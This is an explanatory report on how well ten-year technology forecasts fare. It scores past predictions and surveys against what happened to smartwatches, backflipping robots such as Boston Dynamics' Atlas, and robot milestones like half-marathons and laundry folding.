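# Forecasting technology ten years ahead: smartwatches, backflipping robots and predictions about AI

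## What a ten-year technology forecast claims

Technology forecasting means predicting which machines, materials and techniques people will invent, when, how well the inventions will perform and how fast they will spread. This is roughly the definition in the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a study by a committee of American experts for the US defence establishment. The committee dates the modern practice to 1945, when a group under the engineer Theodore von Kármán surveyed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces and proposed future research. In the 1950s and 1960s the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Other forecasters extend measured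 trends, build models or write scenarios.

Technology is hard to forecast ten years ahead with any of these methods. Someone in 2005 would probably not have predicted the smartwatches that people were buying in 2015, or the humanoid robot that did a backflip in 2017. Elon University's timeline of predictions that scientists and futurists made from 2000 to 2006 lists genetic profiling, human cloning, autopilot vehicles and adaptable materials under 2015, and "ubiquitous robots" under 2016 to 2025. People are now making forecasts for 2036. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, for instance, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives his expectations for humanoid robots, self-driving cars and language models up to 1 January of that year. If the forecasts for 2015 were so far off, how useful is a forecast of AI in 2036?

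That depends on what the forecaster claimed. "The technology of 2036" covers several different claims, and they go wrong for different reasons.

### Four kinds of forecast

There are several kinds of forecast about a technology such as the self-driving car. A *capability forecast* is a claim that something will be technically possible by a date, for example that a car will be able to drive itself down a motorway by 2020. A *product forecast* is a claim that a particular kind of device will be on sale by a date, for example that an ordinary buyer will be able to order such a car from a dealer by 2020. An *adoption forecast* is about how many people will use the technology, such as one commuter in ten. A forecast of *social effects* is about what that use will change, for example that city centres will need fewer car parks.

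People often confuse forecasts about capabilities with forecasts about products. ITPro's *2020 vision*, a look back at predictions for that year, reports that Honda, Toyota and other carmakers pledged self-driving cars on the motorway by 2020, and adds that such cars are either already here or decades away, depending on the definition. A test vehicle with an engineer on board could fulfil the capability forecast but not the product forecast.

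Social effects are in some ways the hardest of the four to predict, and the National Research Council's definition omits them. In *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, Kevin Kelly, who writes the blog The Technium, reports that the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke thought anyone could imagine the automobile, because anyone could imagine a carriage without a horse. Clarke thought it was harder to imagine the vast car parks and drive-through services that followed once everybody had a car.

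A survey from the autumn of 2004 shows how easily the four kinds of forecast get mixed. For *The Future of the Internet*, Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005) put 14 statements about the coming decade to 1,286 people, most of them technology experts and about half of them online since before 1993. Respondents could agree with a statement, disagree with it or challenge its wording. One statement held that by 2014 engineers would have solved the security problems of networks, that Americans would cast more than half of their votes online, and that turnout would rise as a result. This statement combines a capability forecast, an adoption forecast and a forecast of a social effect. Of the respondents, 32% agreed, 35% disagreed and 15% challenged it, but these figures don't show which of the three claims people doubted.

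Fox and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty. They had also proposed that the internt would greatly enlarge people's social networks and that this would increase trust in society. 27% of respondents challenged this statement, the highest share for any of the 14 statements. Many of them agreed that networks would grow but disagreed that trust would increase. One anonymous respondent distinguished capability from adoption when responding to the claim that a computer would replace the television at the centre of the living room: "Functionality will be there, but full adoption will not."

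### Wrong answers and questions nobody asked

Another of the 14 statements was a fairly straightforward adoption forecast that by 2014, 90% of all Americans would go online from home over high-speed networks dramatically faster than those of 2004. At the time, 34% of American adults had broadband at home or at work. Among respondents, 52% agreed, 20% disagreed, 8% challenged the statement and 20% gave no answer, so about two in three of those who answered agreed.

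According to the Pew Research Center's *Home Broadband 2015* (2015), 70% of American adults had broadband at home in 2013 and 67% in 2015. The experts had the direction right but overshot by some twenty percentage points. This is an ordinary forecasting error, because Fox and colleagues asked a question whose answer anyone could look up ten years later.

The same Pew survey found that 68% of American adults owned a smartphone by 2015, about as many as had broadband at home. None of the 14 statements in the 2004 questionnaire concerned how many people would go online by phone, so there is no forecast of smartphone use to check. Fox and colleagues had taken their topics from their own earlier research and from recent news, which in 2004 meant file-sharing, online voting and attacks on the network.

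The survey didn't ask about the subject, but some respondents brought it up themselves. One wanted a single pocket-sized device, for no more than $300, that would handle calls, e-mail, Wi-Fi and video. Another, writing about the living-room computer, expected media to become "small, personalized, and wearable". These ideas were therefore around in 2004, but because the survey didn't ask its 1,286 respondents about them, we can't tell whether these two spoke for many others or for hardly anyone.

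Smartphones, which Fox and colleagues did not ask about, probably also drew users away from home broadband, which they did ask about. Between 2013 and 2015, the share of adults with home broadband fell by three points, while the share with a smartphone but no home broadband rose from 8% to 13%. Many people in the latter group told Pew that their phone did everything they needed online, though cost mattered too. This shift can't explain all of the forecast's error, because the share of adults with either a smartphone or home broadband was 80% in 2015, still ten points short.

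Clarke made a related distinction between failures of nerve and failures of imagination in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), in a chapter that the website Fabius Maximus reposted in 2017. In a failure of nerve, an expert has all the relevant facts but will not accept where they lead. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, for example, "proved" that flying machines were impossible although others had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons well from the known facts, but a vital fact is still undiscovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of. He could not have foreseen the spectroscope, which is used to identify a star's chemistry from its light.

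Clarke's distinction differs slightly from the one between asked and unasked questions. Comte asked whether we could know the chemistry of the stars, and he answered wrongly. Clarke's example of X-rays is closer to an unasked question. He writes that before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895, not even the most daring prophet had suggested that a doctor might look inside a living body. The physicist Ernest Rutherford, like Comte, gave a wrong answer. He often made fun of people who expected to harness the energy of the atom, and five years after his death other physicists started the first chain reaction. The difference matters for learning from the past, because people can score and study a recorded wrong answer but have no record of an unasked question, which they notice only once the invention has arrived.

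Fox and colleagues also asked their respondents to look back over the previous ten years, and the respondents described both sorts of error. Distance learning and online voting had come more slowly than they had expected. One respondent wrote of the decade's largest change, "E-mail was expected. The Web took us completely by surprise."

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, propose treating the choice of forecasting questions as a separate skill and assessing it partly through the judgments of other forecasters, since no later event can show that a question was worth asking. That may help with questions somebody has already thought of, but it is harder to see how it would have produced a question about X-rays in 1890, before they were discovered.

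### How to score a forecast

The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it is about. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied long-range forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines it as forecasting with a horizon of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he tried to find out how accurate such forecasts had been, but mostly found reasons why their accuracy is hard to determine.

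The obvious measure of accuracy is the *hit rate*, the share of judgeable forecasts that came true, but scorers can disagree about which forecasts are judgeable. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. He contrasts it with a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use some time between 1972 and 1988. Because "reliable" has no exact meaning, a strict scorer and a lenient one will reach different verdicts, and a third will throw the forecast out, so three people can compute three hit rates from one list. Brooks's prediction that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands is hard to score for the same reason, though he has promised to score himself every 1 January. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected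 with even the best-known long-range studies he looked at ever went back to check them.

A forecaster can also raise a hit rate by choosing easy claims, such as that there will be more than five billion people in ten years. To judge the hit rate fairly, a reader needs to know the *base rate*, which is how often similar claims have come true, or similar events have happened, in the past. The past cases used to calculate it are the *reference class*. For some questions the class is easy to pick. For example, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether the majority party in a stable democracy would still have its majority two elections later, and there are plenty of past elections to count.

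With new technology, it is rarely obvious which past cases to use for comparison. Suppose someone claims that a robot that folds laundry will be on sale by 2036. One reader might compare the claim with past forecasts of household gadgets, another with past forecasts by roboticists, and a third with machines that had already worked in a laboratory ten years before the date in question. These three classes may well have different base rates, and no fact about the robot settles which class is right. The National Research Council describes one method for making the choice more systematic. At least five experts list as many comparable past cases as they can and rate how similar each one is. An administrator then applies a rule fixed in advance, such as forecasting whatever happened in the most similar case. The rule makes it harder to pick the precedent one likes, though the similarity ratings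 are still opinions.

The last measure, *calibration*, is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of ten forecasts a probability of 90% and five come true, the hit rate is 50%, whereas a well-calibrated forecaster would have got about nine right. If the forecasts were independent and each really had a 90% chance, five or fewer would come true in only about one in 600 such sets, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If they all rested on one assumption, such as batteries getting much cheaper, a single mistake could make five of them wrong, and the result would be weaker evidence of poor calibration. Had the forecaster given each forecast a probability of 50% instead, five hits would be exactly what a calibrated forecaster would expect. Muehlhauser uses this comparison to show why a hit rate means little when forecasters do not state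 their confidence, which they seldom did in the long-range studies he examined.

The 52% who agreed about broadband in the 2004 survey are a share of respondents, so the figure should not be read as a 52% probability. Each of them might have been nearly certain or only just inclined to agree.

Good calibration doesn't by itself make a forecaster useful, since anyone can be perfectly calibrated by giving 50% to a series of coin tosses. An overconfident forecaster who gives ten claims 90% each and gets five right may still be worth listening to. If claims that specific usually come true one time in twenty, the list contains real information, and a reader who knows the record can replace each 90% with 50%. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, also separates calibration from usefulness in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. His example is a well-known book of forecasts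 for the year 2000 by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Later judges found about 45% of the forecasts accurate, while Muehlhauser read the two men as 90 to 95% confident. Karnofsky accepts that they were overconfident but denies that this makes their forecasts worthless.

People draw two opposite lessons about AI from past forecasting errors. The first is to ignore the predictions. Karnofsky reports this as a common response to his view that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. The economist Tyler Cowen asks how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and sceptics conclude that people should set aside theories of the future and work on reducing suffering today, even when the sceptics can find no flaw in a particular argument. The second lesson is to widen the range of dates. If experts have misjudged timing in both directions, advanced AI may arrive earlier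 or later than a forecaster's best guess. The claim that nothing much will happen by 2036 is also a ten-year forecast, with the same poor record.

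## Smartwatches: what was expected and what was sold

Someone in 2005 might not have predicted the smartwatches of 2015, but they could already have bought an earlier one. A smartwatch is a wristwatch with a computer that runs programs and usually exchanges data with a phone or another computer. The American company Fossil sold one from 2003, and from 2004 shops also stocked watches that used Microsoft's technology. So some people had foreseen the idea of a smartwatch, but it could still be true that nobody foresaw the date, the form of the device, the number of buyers or how they would use it.

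### Seventeen years of wrist computers

The idea of a smartwatch goes back at least to January 1946, when the cartoonist Chester Gould gave his detective Dick Tracy a two-way radio to wear on his wrist. In June 1998 Seiko Instruments introduced the Ruputer, a watch with a 16-bit processor, a joystick and a screen of 102 by 64 pixels. That same year the engineer Steve Mann built a watch that ran the Linux operating system, though he did not present it publicly until 2000.

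IBM showed a prototype Linux watch in 2000 and afterwards worked with the watchmaker Citizen on an improved version. *Software for Wearable Devices* (2015) dates IBM and Citizen's launch of the WatchPad to 2000, but this treats the two steps as one. IBM ended the project in 2002 without turning it into a consumer product.

Fossil's watch took about four years to develop. The engineer Donald Brewer began in 1999 by trying to fit the software of a Palm handheld organiser into a watch, and he spent the first year struggling to make the device small enough to wear. People at board meetings called it a "boat anchor". The finished Wrist PDA weighed 108 grams, cost $250 and stayed on the market until 2005.

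Bill Gates announced Microsoft's SPOT technology in 2002, and the first watches using it went on sale in 2004. Owners paid a subscription to receive news, weather and share prices from FM radio stations, but the watches could not send anything back. Sales ended in 2008, and Microsoft switched off the broadcasts at the start of 2012.

A few months later a small company called Pebble raised money for a smartwatch on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. The first buyers received their watches in January 2013, though people often date the Pebble to 2012, the year of the campaign. Samsung released the Galaxy Gear later in 2013, and the Apple Watch went on sale on 24 April 2015, almost seventeen years after the Ruputer.

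### What the early watches lacked

Short battery life explains some of the early failures. IBM's first prototype ran for six hours and a later one for twelve, so neither would have lasted from breakfast to bedtime. Battery life explains the Ruputer's failure less well, because its two watch batteries provided about 30 hours of use. In a seven-day test for *iWash* (2020), a paper about a handwashing app, an Apple Watch Series 4 running only Apple's own apps was down to 26% of its charge by the end of the day. People evidently accept a watch that lasts about a day if they can recharge it overnight, whereas Ruputer owners had to buy new batteries.

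Nor did the early watches fail simply because their computers were too weak. The Pebble was less powerful in some respects than the watches that had failed before it:

| Watch | On sale | Screen (pixels) | Working memory | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seiko Ruputer | 1998 | 102 × 64 | 128 KB | Serial cable, infrared |
| IBM WatchPad 1.5 | Never a consumer product | 320 × 240 | 8 MB | Bluetooth |
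| Fossil Wrist PDA | 2003 | 160 × 160 | 8 MB | USB, infrared |
| Pebble | 2013 | 144 × 168 | 128 KB | Bluetooth, to a smartphone |

The Pebble had the same amount of working memory as the Ruputer and one sixty-fourth as much as IBM's watch. The biggest change by 2013 was in the wearer's phone. Ruputer owners copied data from a desktop computer, so the watch was only as up to date as the last transfer. The Pebble only had to display what its owner's phone sent, and that phone had an internet connection and all of the owner's messages. Few people had such a phone in 2003, but most American adults did by 2015.

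This comparison can't prove that the smartphone made the difference. The Pebble was also cheaper than the Wrist PDA, at $99 for its first backers, and it ran for several days on a charge. Sensors had improved too. IBM's watch had an accelerometer, which measures movement, by 2002, but the Apple Watch could also measure the wearer's heart rate. The phone still seems to me the most important of these changes, because a better battery would not have given the Wrist PDA much to display.

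### Forecasts from 1999 to 2008

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the clearest early forecast. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2009 people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and the first piece of jewellery he named was the wristwatch. He also expected people to have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, connected by "body LANs" (small local networks).

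In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil marked the first of these forecasts "Correct" and the second "Essentially correct". Most of his evidence concerns things other than watches, including iPods that runners wore on their sleeves, computers in hearing aids, and a range of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. A phone in a pocket is not really a computer embedded in clothing. His two examples for the wrist were a wearable computer called the Zypad and an LG watch-phone that he compared to a James Bond gadget. His count of "close to a dozen" computers per person included the desktop computer and the printer on the person's desk.

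*Newsweek* listed the forecast about clothing and jewellery as false. In his reply, part of which the Foresight Institute published, Kurzweil again pointed to pockets, belt loops and iPods. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* calls scoring his predictions "a difficult and contentious exercise". In this case the dispute is mostly about the word "commonly". People could buy a computer for the wrist in 2009, but hardly anybody did, so the claim about wristwatches was right about the product and wrong about its adoption. If such watches became common with the Apple Watch, Kurzweil's ten-year forecast was about six years early.

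He deserves more credit for the body network. A phone, a watch and a pair of wireless earphones communicating over Bluetooth are much like what he described, though with far fewer than a dozen devices. The uses he lists in the 2010 essay include phone and pager communication, identity checks for payments, and directions, all of which a modern smartwatch can handle. He also mentions health monitors, but expects them to be woven into underwear.

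Hindsight bias is a risk here, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. Kurzweil's list also included earrings and "other body ornaments", and a reader in 1999 had no way of knowing that the watch was the item to pick out.

The surveys that the Pew Internet Project and Elon University ran in these years are a useful check because they reached hundreds of experts instead of one enthusiast. Only one of the 14 statements in the 2004 survey by Fox and colleagues mentioned computers in clothes. It was a prediction about surveillance, that networked devices in clothes, appliances, cars and phones would lead to increasing numbers of arrests by 2014. Of the respondents, 59% agreed and 15% disagreed, and hardly anyone questioned the assumption that such devices would spread. They were thinking about governments and businesses watching the wearer, and few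 of them seem to have considered that people would pay a few hundred dollars to monitor themselves.

Fossil's and Microsoft's watches were both on the market while the respondents were filling in that questionnaire. Two years later, *The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006) asked 742 people about seven scenarios for 2020, none of which concerned wearable devices. One respondent, Michael Dahan, predicted that before 2020 every newborn child in industrialised countries would receive an implanted chip, ostensibly to provide personal and medical data. He foresaw a demand for health data from the body but badly misjudged how people would collect it.

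The third survey ran from December 2007 to March 2008, a few months after the first iPhone went on sale. According to Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet* (2008), 77% of the 578 experts agreed that the mobile phone would be the main internet connection for most people in the world by 2020. In response to another scenario, 64% agreed that people would commonly talk to their computers and type on projected keyboards in the air.

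Several respondents described wearable devices in their own words, though none of the four described here put the computer on the wrist. Tiffany Shlain, the founder of the Webby Awards, came closest to the fitness watch. She imagined a physical way of using computers that could be part of people's exercise, but joked that answering e-mail would then be the workout. Josh Quittner, a technology journalist, expected people to talk through a tiny device in the ear. Jim Kohlenberger, who directed a coalition for internet telephony, imagined badges that would recognise speech and act as personal assistants. The writer David Brin proposed eyeglasses that track the eyes and sensors on the teeth.

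### The experts' view in 2014

Smartwatches were much easier to forecast by 2014, because Pebble and Samsung were already selling them. Pew Research Center's *The Internet of Things Will Thrive by 2025* (2014) asked 1,606 experts whether networked objects would have widespread and beneficial effects on everyday life by 2025, and 83% said yes. Its summary of their answers included the prediction that many people would wear connected devices that gave them feedback on their activities, health and fitness. This was a good description of how people would use smartwatches, but a less impressive forecast of demand, since "many people" could mean almost any number.

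The objections are more specific, so they are easier to score. One respondent, a consultancy co-founder, predicted that networked wearables would "remain a toy for the wealthy" and compared the Samsung watch and Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small display, to the calculator watches of the 1970s. In effect, the respondent used past wearable gadgets as the reference class, and few of those had succeeded. The comparison proved accurate for Google Glass, which Google stopped selling to consumers in January 2015, but not for the watch. A forecaster who had treated the watch as a phone accessory might have predicted success, and in 2014 it would have been hard to tell which comparison was better.

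Karl Fogel, a partner at a software consultancy, gave a different reason for doubt. He argued that attention is scarce, and that a device worn in public is of limited use if its owner can't politely give it enough attention. This seems right for a computer that requires long concentration. Smartwatches avoided much of the problem because a wearer can read a notification at a glance, and the watch can count steps or record a pulse without the wearer's attention.

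### How many people bought one

Pebble sold a little over two million watches in total. Apple does not publish its watch sales, but one outside estimate is that it sold 4.2 million in the Apple Watch's first quarter on sale. Another is that the watch had more than 115 million users by December 2022, or about one person in seventy worldwide.

The market is now much larger but has stopped growing quickly. Manufacturers shipped 37.08 million smartwatches in the second quarter of 2026, 4.2% fewer than a year earlier, along with 10.92 million fitness bands, according to figures from the research company IDC in TechNode's *IDC* (2026). At that rate, the industry ships as many smartwatches in five days as Pebble ever sold. These shipments count against the "toy for the wealthy" forecast, and so do the prices. *Your smartwatch is probably good enough, and the market knows it* (Sood, 2026) describes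 a range from cheap watches that cover the basics to expensive ones full of health features.

Forecasts of the market's growth are uncertain even over periods much shorter than ten years. According to Nation Thailand's *Apple drives smartwatch rebound as Samsung slumps in health-led upgrade cycle* (2026), Counterpoint, another research company, found that shipments rose by 4% in the first quarter of 2026. They fell by 4% in the second quarter, according to Sood, who adds that Counterpoint expects growth of 1% for the year. Shipments were therefore roughly flat over the first half, and the forecast depends on a slightly better second half.

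Even the past figures depend on what counts as a smartwatch. Omdia (2026), a third research company, reports that smartwatch shipments rose by 6% in the second quarter, while IDC and Counterpoint both found a fall. Omdia counts simpler models separately as "basic watches", whose shipments fell by 3%. The definition also affects Apple's apparent share of smartwatch shipments, which was 46% in Omdia's count for the second quarter but 23% in Counterpoint's for the first. Whether a 2015 forecast of smartwatch shipments in 2026 was right could therefore depend on which company's count is used.

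The companies agree more closely about what people want from the watches. Sood names workouts and notifications as the everyday uses, and Counterpoint credits health tracking with much of the demand for new models. *Visualizing Information on Smartwatch Faces* (2023), a review of watch-face designs, found that health and fitness data were the most commonly displayed information, ahead of weather. The same researchers had earlier asked wearers what their own watches showed and got a similar result. Both studies measured what is on the screen, so they may understate the importance of notifications, which appear only when a message arrives.

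Some buyers now choose trackers without a screen, which Omdia reports made up more than 15% of basic-band shipments in the second quarter of 2026. Seiko, IBM and Fossil had all tried to fit a general-purpose computer on the wrist, but these buyers want a sensor they can wear day and night, with its readings shown on their phones.

### Which part people missed

People anticipated the smartwatch and partly anticipated its use. Microsoft's watches already delivered short pieces of information to the wrist, and Kurzweil had compared body-worn computers to pagers. Forecasts made before 2008 more clearly missed health and fitness, although the experts of 2014 got them right. Fossil and IBM misjudged the form by building small computers, when most buyers turned out to want a phone accessory.

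The largest error was about the size and timing of demand. Kurzweil and the early manufacturers expected it too soon, and the sceptics of 2014 expected too little of it just before it grew. Both errors are understandable. By 2008, wrist computers had sold badly for ten years, and nothing about them suggested that the next ten years would be different. Demand changed because of the smartphone. The experts who answered Elon University's survey that winter had most of the information they needed to foresee this, as about three quarters of them expected the phone to become most people's main internet connection. But none of the survey's eight scenarios covered what else people might buy once they carried such a phone.

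## Backflipping robots: what was known before 2017

Somersaulting robots, like smartwatches, existed long before most people noticed them. On 16 November 2017 Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas doing a backflip. The company's founder, Marc Raibert, had been making robots somersault since the 1980s. In 1986 his Leg Laboratory, which moved from Carnegie Mellon University to MIT, got a two-legged machine to do a forward flip.

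### The first somersaults

*Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion* (Raibert, Brown and colleagues, 1989) includes a chapter by Jessica Hodgins and Raibert about a robot that did flips. They published a journal version, "Biped Gymnastics", in 1990. A boom held the robot to a circular path with a radius of 2.5 metres, so it could run, jump and pitch forwards but couldn't fall sideways. Its hydraulic power and instructions came through a cable. The researchers needed about 20 attempts to find settings that worked, adjusting them by hand after each one. After that, the robot landed nine flips out of ten when all its parts were working.

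In 1992 Robert Playter, a former college gymnast, and Raibert repeated the feat with a robot that had no boom and could fall in any direction. It still drew its power through a cable. *Dynamic Legged Locomotion in Robots and Animals* (Raibert, Playter and colleagues, 1995) reports that it landed seven out of ten somersaults on its best day. The public could see the robot in the 1993 Hollywood film *Rising Sun*.

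### What a flip demands

A robot in mid-air has nothing to push against. It can't change its speed, or its angular momentum (roughly, the amount of spin it carries), until it lands, so most of the work has to happen before take-off. If the robot leaves the ground with upward speed *v*, gravity *g* brings it back to the same height after 2*v*/*g* seconds. In that time it has to turn through a full circle, or 2π radians, so the rate of rotation it needs is

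ω = 2π ÷ (2*v*/*g*) = π*g*/*v*

The 1986 robot took off at 3.4 metres per second, which gave it about 0.69 seconds in the air, so it had to spin at about 520 degrees per second to complete the flip. Hodgins and Raibert also did a fuller calculation that accounted for the lean of the body and the swing of the legs. This gave a required rate of 568 degrees per second, and the robot reached 571.

By the formula, a robot can jump higher and spin more slowly, or jump lower and spin faster. Hodgins and Raibert chose the highest jump possible because they thought a hard landing would remove extra height more easily than extra spin. The robot ran up at 2.5 metres per second and took one high hop to bring its feet together. It then planted both feet further forward than usual, which converted some of its forward speed into upward speed, and pushed off with full force. As it pushed off, its hip motors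 threw the body forwards until it was turning at 450 degrees per second.

The robot then tucked by shortening its legs, which brought their mass closer to the axis of rotation and made it spin faster, as a skater does by pulling in her arms. When its body had fallen to a height of 0.7 metres, it extended its legs again and positioned its feet. After touchdown it pushed off more gently than in a normal step and used its ordinary balancing program to stop the rotation.

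A robot spinning at 500 degrees per second will be 25 degrees short if it lands a twentieth of a second early. The 1986 robot did not try to correct its spin in the air, but the 1992 robot extended its legs to slow the spin or retracted them to speed it up. In one successful somersault, its computer estimated that it would turn 84 degrees too far. Extending the legs cut the spin from 606 to 463 degrees per second. The robot landed at 325 degrees instead of the intended 350, leaning back slightly, and kept running.

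Both were forward flips. A backflip reverses the direction of spin but needs the same momentum, tuck, timing and landing. Atlas also had jointed legs, which are harder to control in a jump than the telescoping legs of the Leg Laboratory's robots.

### Why a door can be harder

Hodgins and Raibert explained why a fairly simple program could produce such a spectacular movement. The laboratory floor is the same for every attempt and almost nothing disturbs the robot in the air, so if it takes off the same way each time, it will land in nearly the same way. They compared this to sending a spacecraft to the moon, where the engines burn for a set period and then make only occasional corrections.

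Playter found that somersaults need even less active control than he had assumed. He built a wooden doll about a foot long, with arms on springs but no motors, sensors or computer, and launched it with its body straight. The doll twisted as it turned when its arms were fixed, but it did several somersaults without twisting when they could move on suitable springs. In MIT News' *Aerobatics, running* (1995), Playter said that he had arrived at the laboratory believing that athletes had great skills, and that his experience there had tempered this view. He and Raibert added that their robots still fell far short of the grace and agility of animals.

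A robot has much less to rely on when it opens an unfamiliar door. It has to find the handle, work out which way it turns and how hard to pull, and stay balanced while the door resists. Cloth is harder to handle, because a dropped shirt can lie in countless shapes and changes shape whenever the robot touches it. A fixed sequence of movements that folds one shirt may well fail on the next, even if the shirts are identical.

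A flip is still hard, because the robot needs legs that are very powerful for their weight and has to withstand failed attempts. But once engineers have built such a robot, they can test one movement in one place until it works.

### The falls of 2015

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in June 2015, two and a half years before Atlas's backflip. The robots had up to an hour to complete a course modelled on a disaster site. They had to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble or clear debris, climb some stairs and do a surprise task. Several teams used an earlier version of Atlas.

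The winning robot, from the South Korean university KAIST, finished in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, according to Carnegie Mellon University (2015). Gill Pratt, who organised the challenge, estimated that a person could do the same tasks in five minutes. MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* describes other robots grabbing at empty air or walking into walls. Ackerman and Guizzo recall in *DARPA Robotics Challenge* that the door gave so much trouble that people at the event joked about stopping a robot uprising by closing the doors.

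*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own accounts of what went wrong. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. Small differences between the practice course and the real one caused many of the problems. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and another team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell. Operators controlled much of what the robots did from a distance, and they also made mistakes, with at least one major error in each of the top six teams.

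Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot in the finals fell because it was moving too fast. The robots fell because of mistaken commands, software bugs and misjudged contact with the world, whereas a backflip depends mainly on power and on control of fast movement. The finals were therefore poor evidence about backflips, though they were good evidence about tasks like opening doors and using drills. A forecaster who took the things humanoids tried in 2015 as the reference class would have been too pessimistic about the backflip.

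People disagreed about the finals at the time. About a month later, Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* called the competition a failure. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* pointed out that the robots had hung from safety tethers in the trials of December 2013, so they could hardly fall. On this view, the falls in the finals were a sign of progress, because the teams now trusted their robots enough to let them walk unsupported. Both views are reasonable, since the first is about how useful the robots were and the second is about how fast they were improving.

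### Atlas in November 2017

The Atlas in the backflip video was a different machine from the one at the finals. According to an NPR story that WBEZ carried, it weighed about 75 kilograms, down from 150, and stood about 1.5 metres tall, down from 1.9. Engineers had saved weight by building hydraulic channels into the robot's structure instead of using separate hoses. It also ran on a battery, so it didn't need the boom used in 1986 or the cable used in 1992.

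*Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Can Do Backflips Now* (John, 2017) notes that at the end of the video, Atlas misses its landing and hits the box it had jumped from. The video shows that Atlas could do a backflip at least once, but not how many attempts the company made, and Boston Dynamics did not answer NPR's questions. We therefore know the success rates of the 1986 and 1992 robots better than that of Atlas.

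In 2007, an engineer who knew the Leg Laboratory's work would probably have agreed that a humanoid could one day do a backflip, but would have found it much harder to say when. In 1992, when the cable seemed to be the only obstacle, the same engineer might have said "by 2000". Atlas came out of a competition that DARPA announced in 2012, which nobody could have learned about from a robotics paper in 2007. Forecasting a capability ten years ahead therefore partly requires predicting what someone will decide to fund.

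### From one trick to general ability

Rodney Brooks, whose forecasts for 2036 appear earlier in this report, warned in a 2017 essay against confusing performance with competence. When we see a person do something difficult, we can reasonably guess what else they can do. A gymnast who can do a backflip can certainly open a door and can probably fold a shirt. Brooks argued that people guess the same way about machines and get it wrong, because engineers can build a machine that does one thing very well and nothing related to it.

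Douglas Stephen, a researcher who had competed in the DARPA challenge with an earlier Atlas, came close to this inference. He told NPR that a robot "doesn't need to do a back-flip", but that the backflip was evidence that engineers were getting much closer to robots as good as an average person. He was partly right, because strong, light legs and fast balance control are useful for walking over rubble as well as for acrobatics, and the older Atlas had been heavy and hard to maintain. The backflip was therefore evidence about the robot's body and its control of fast movement, but very weak evidence about its hands or its ability to cope with a door it had never seen.

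### A race and a pile of laundry

In a 2016 survey, AI researchers estimated when machines would reach various milestones, including two that involved robots. The median estimate was about 12 years, or 2028, for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners in a five-kilometre race through city streets. For a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee, it was under six years, or about 2022.

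For a long time the race looked like the harder task. In April 2025, 21 robots started a humanoid half-marathon in Beijing and six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took two hours and 40 minutes, fell once and needed several battery changes. The fastest man in the parallel human race finished in a little over an hour. In 2026, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of about 57 minutes.

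At Honor's average pace, five kilometres would take just under 12 minutes, compared with a men's road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds. Two-legged robots therefore reached the necessary speed about two years before the median date. A strict scorer could still leave the question open, because the robots ran in their own lane and did not race elite runners over five kilometres.

By contrast, the median date forecast for laundry folding passed four years ago, and although robots do now fold clothes, apparently nobody has shown one matching a shop employee's speed and quality on an ordinary mixture of garments. In one of the more careful demonstrations, the start-up Dyna Robotics reported in 2025 that its robot had folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a success rate above 99%, at about 60% of human speed. Napkins are flat and all the same size, which makes them much easier to fold than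 a basket of shirts and socks.

The researchers expected robots to do laundry about six years before winning the race, and they got the order wrong. The mistake is more striking because a robot has to beat the best people in the world to win the race but only has to match an average worker at laundry. The researchers may have paid too much attention to how well people do each task and too little to how much the task varies between attempts. Running is mostly the same step repeated on a road that hardly changes. These are only two items, though, and other pairs might have come out in the expected order.

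### Can robots learn dexterity by watching?

Brooks made a more specific argument in September 2025, when several companies were training humanoids on videos of people using their hands. He thinks this won't produce dexterity, because video leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks cites an experiment in which a woman lit a match in a few seconds, then took about four times as long after researchers numbed her fingertips, even though she could still see the match.

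He also questions the usual comparison with AI's successes in speech, images and text. He argues that engineers in those fields could use recording methods refined over decades to capture what matters to human ears and eyes. No comparable method exists for recording touch, so a robotics company can't expect the same result just by collecting more data.

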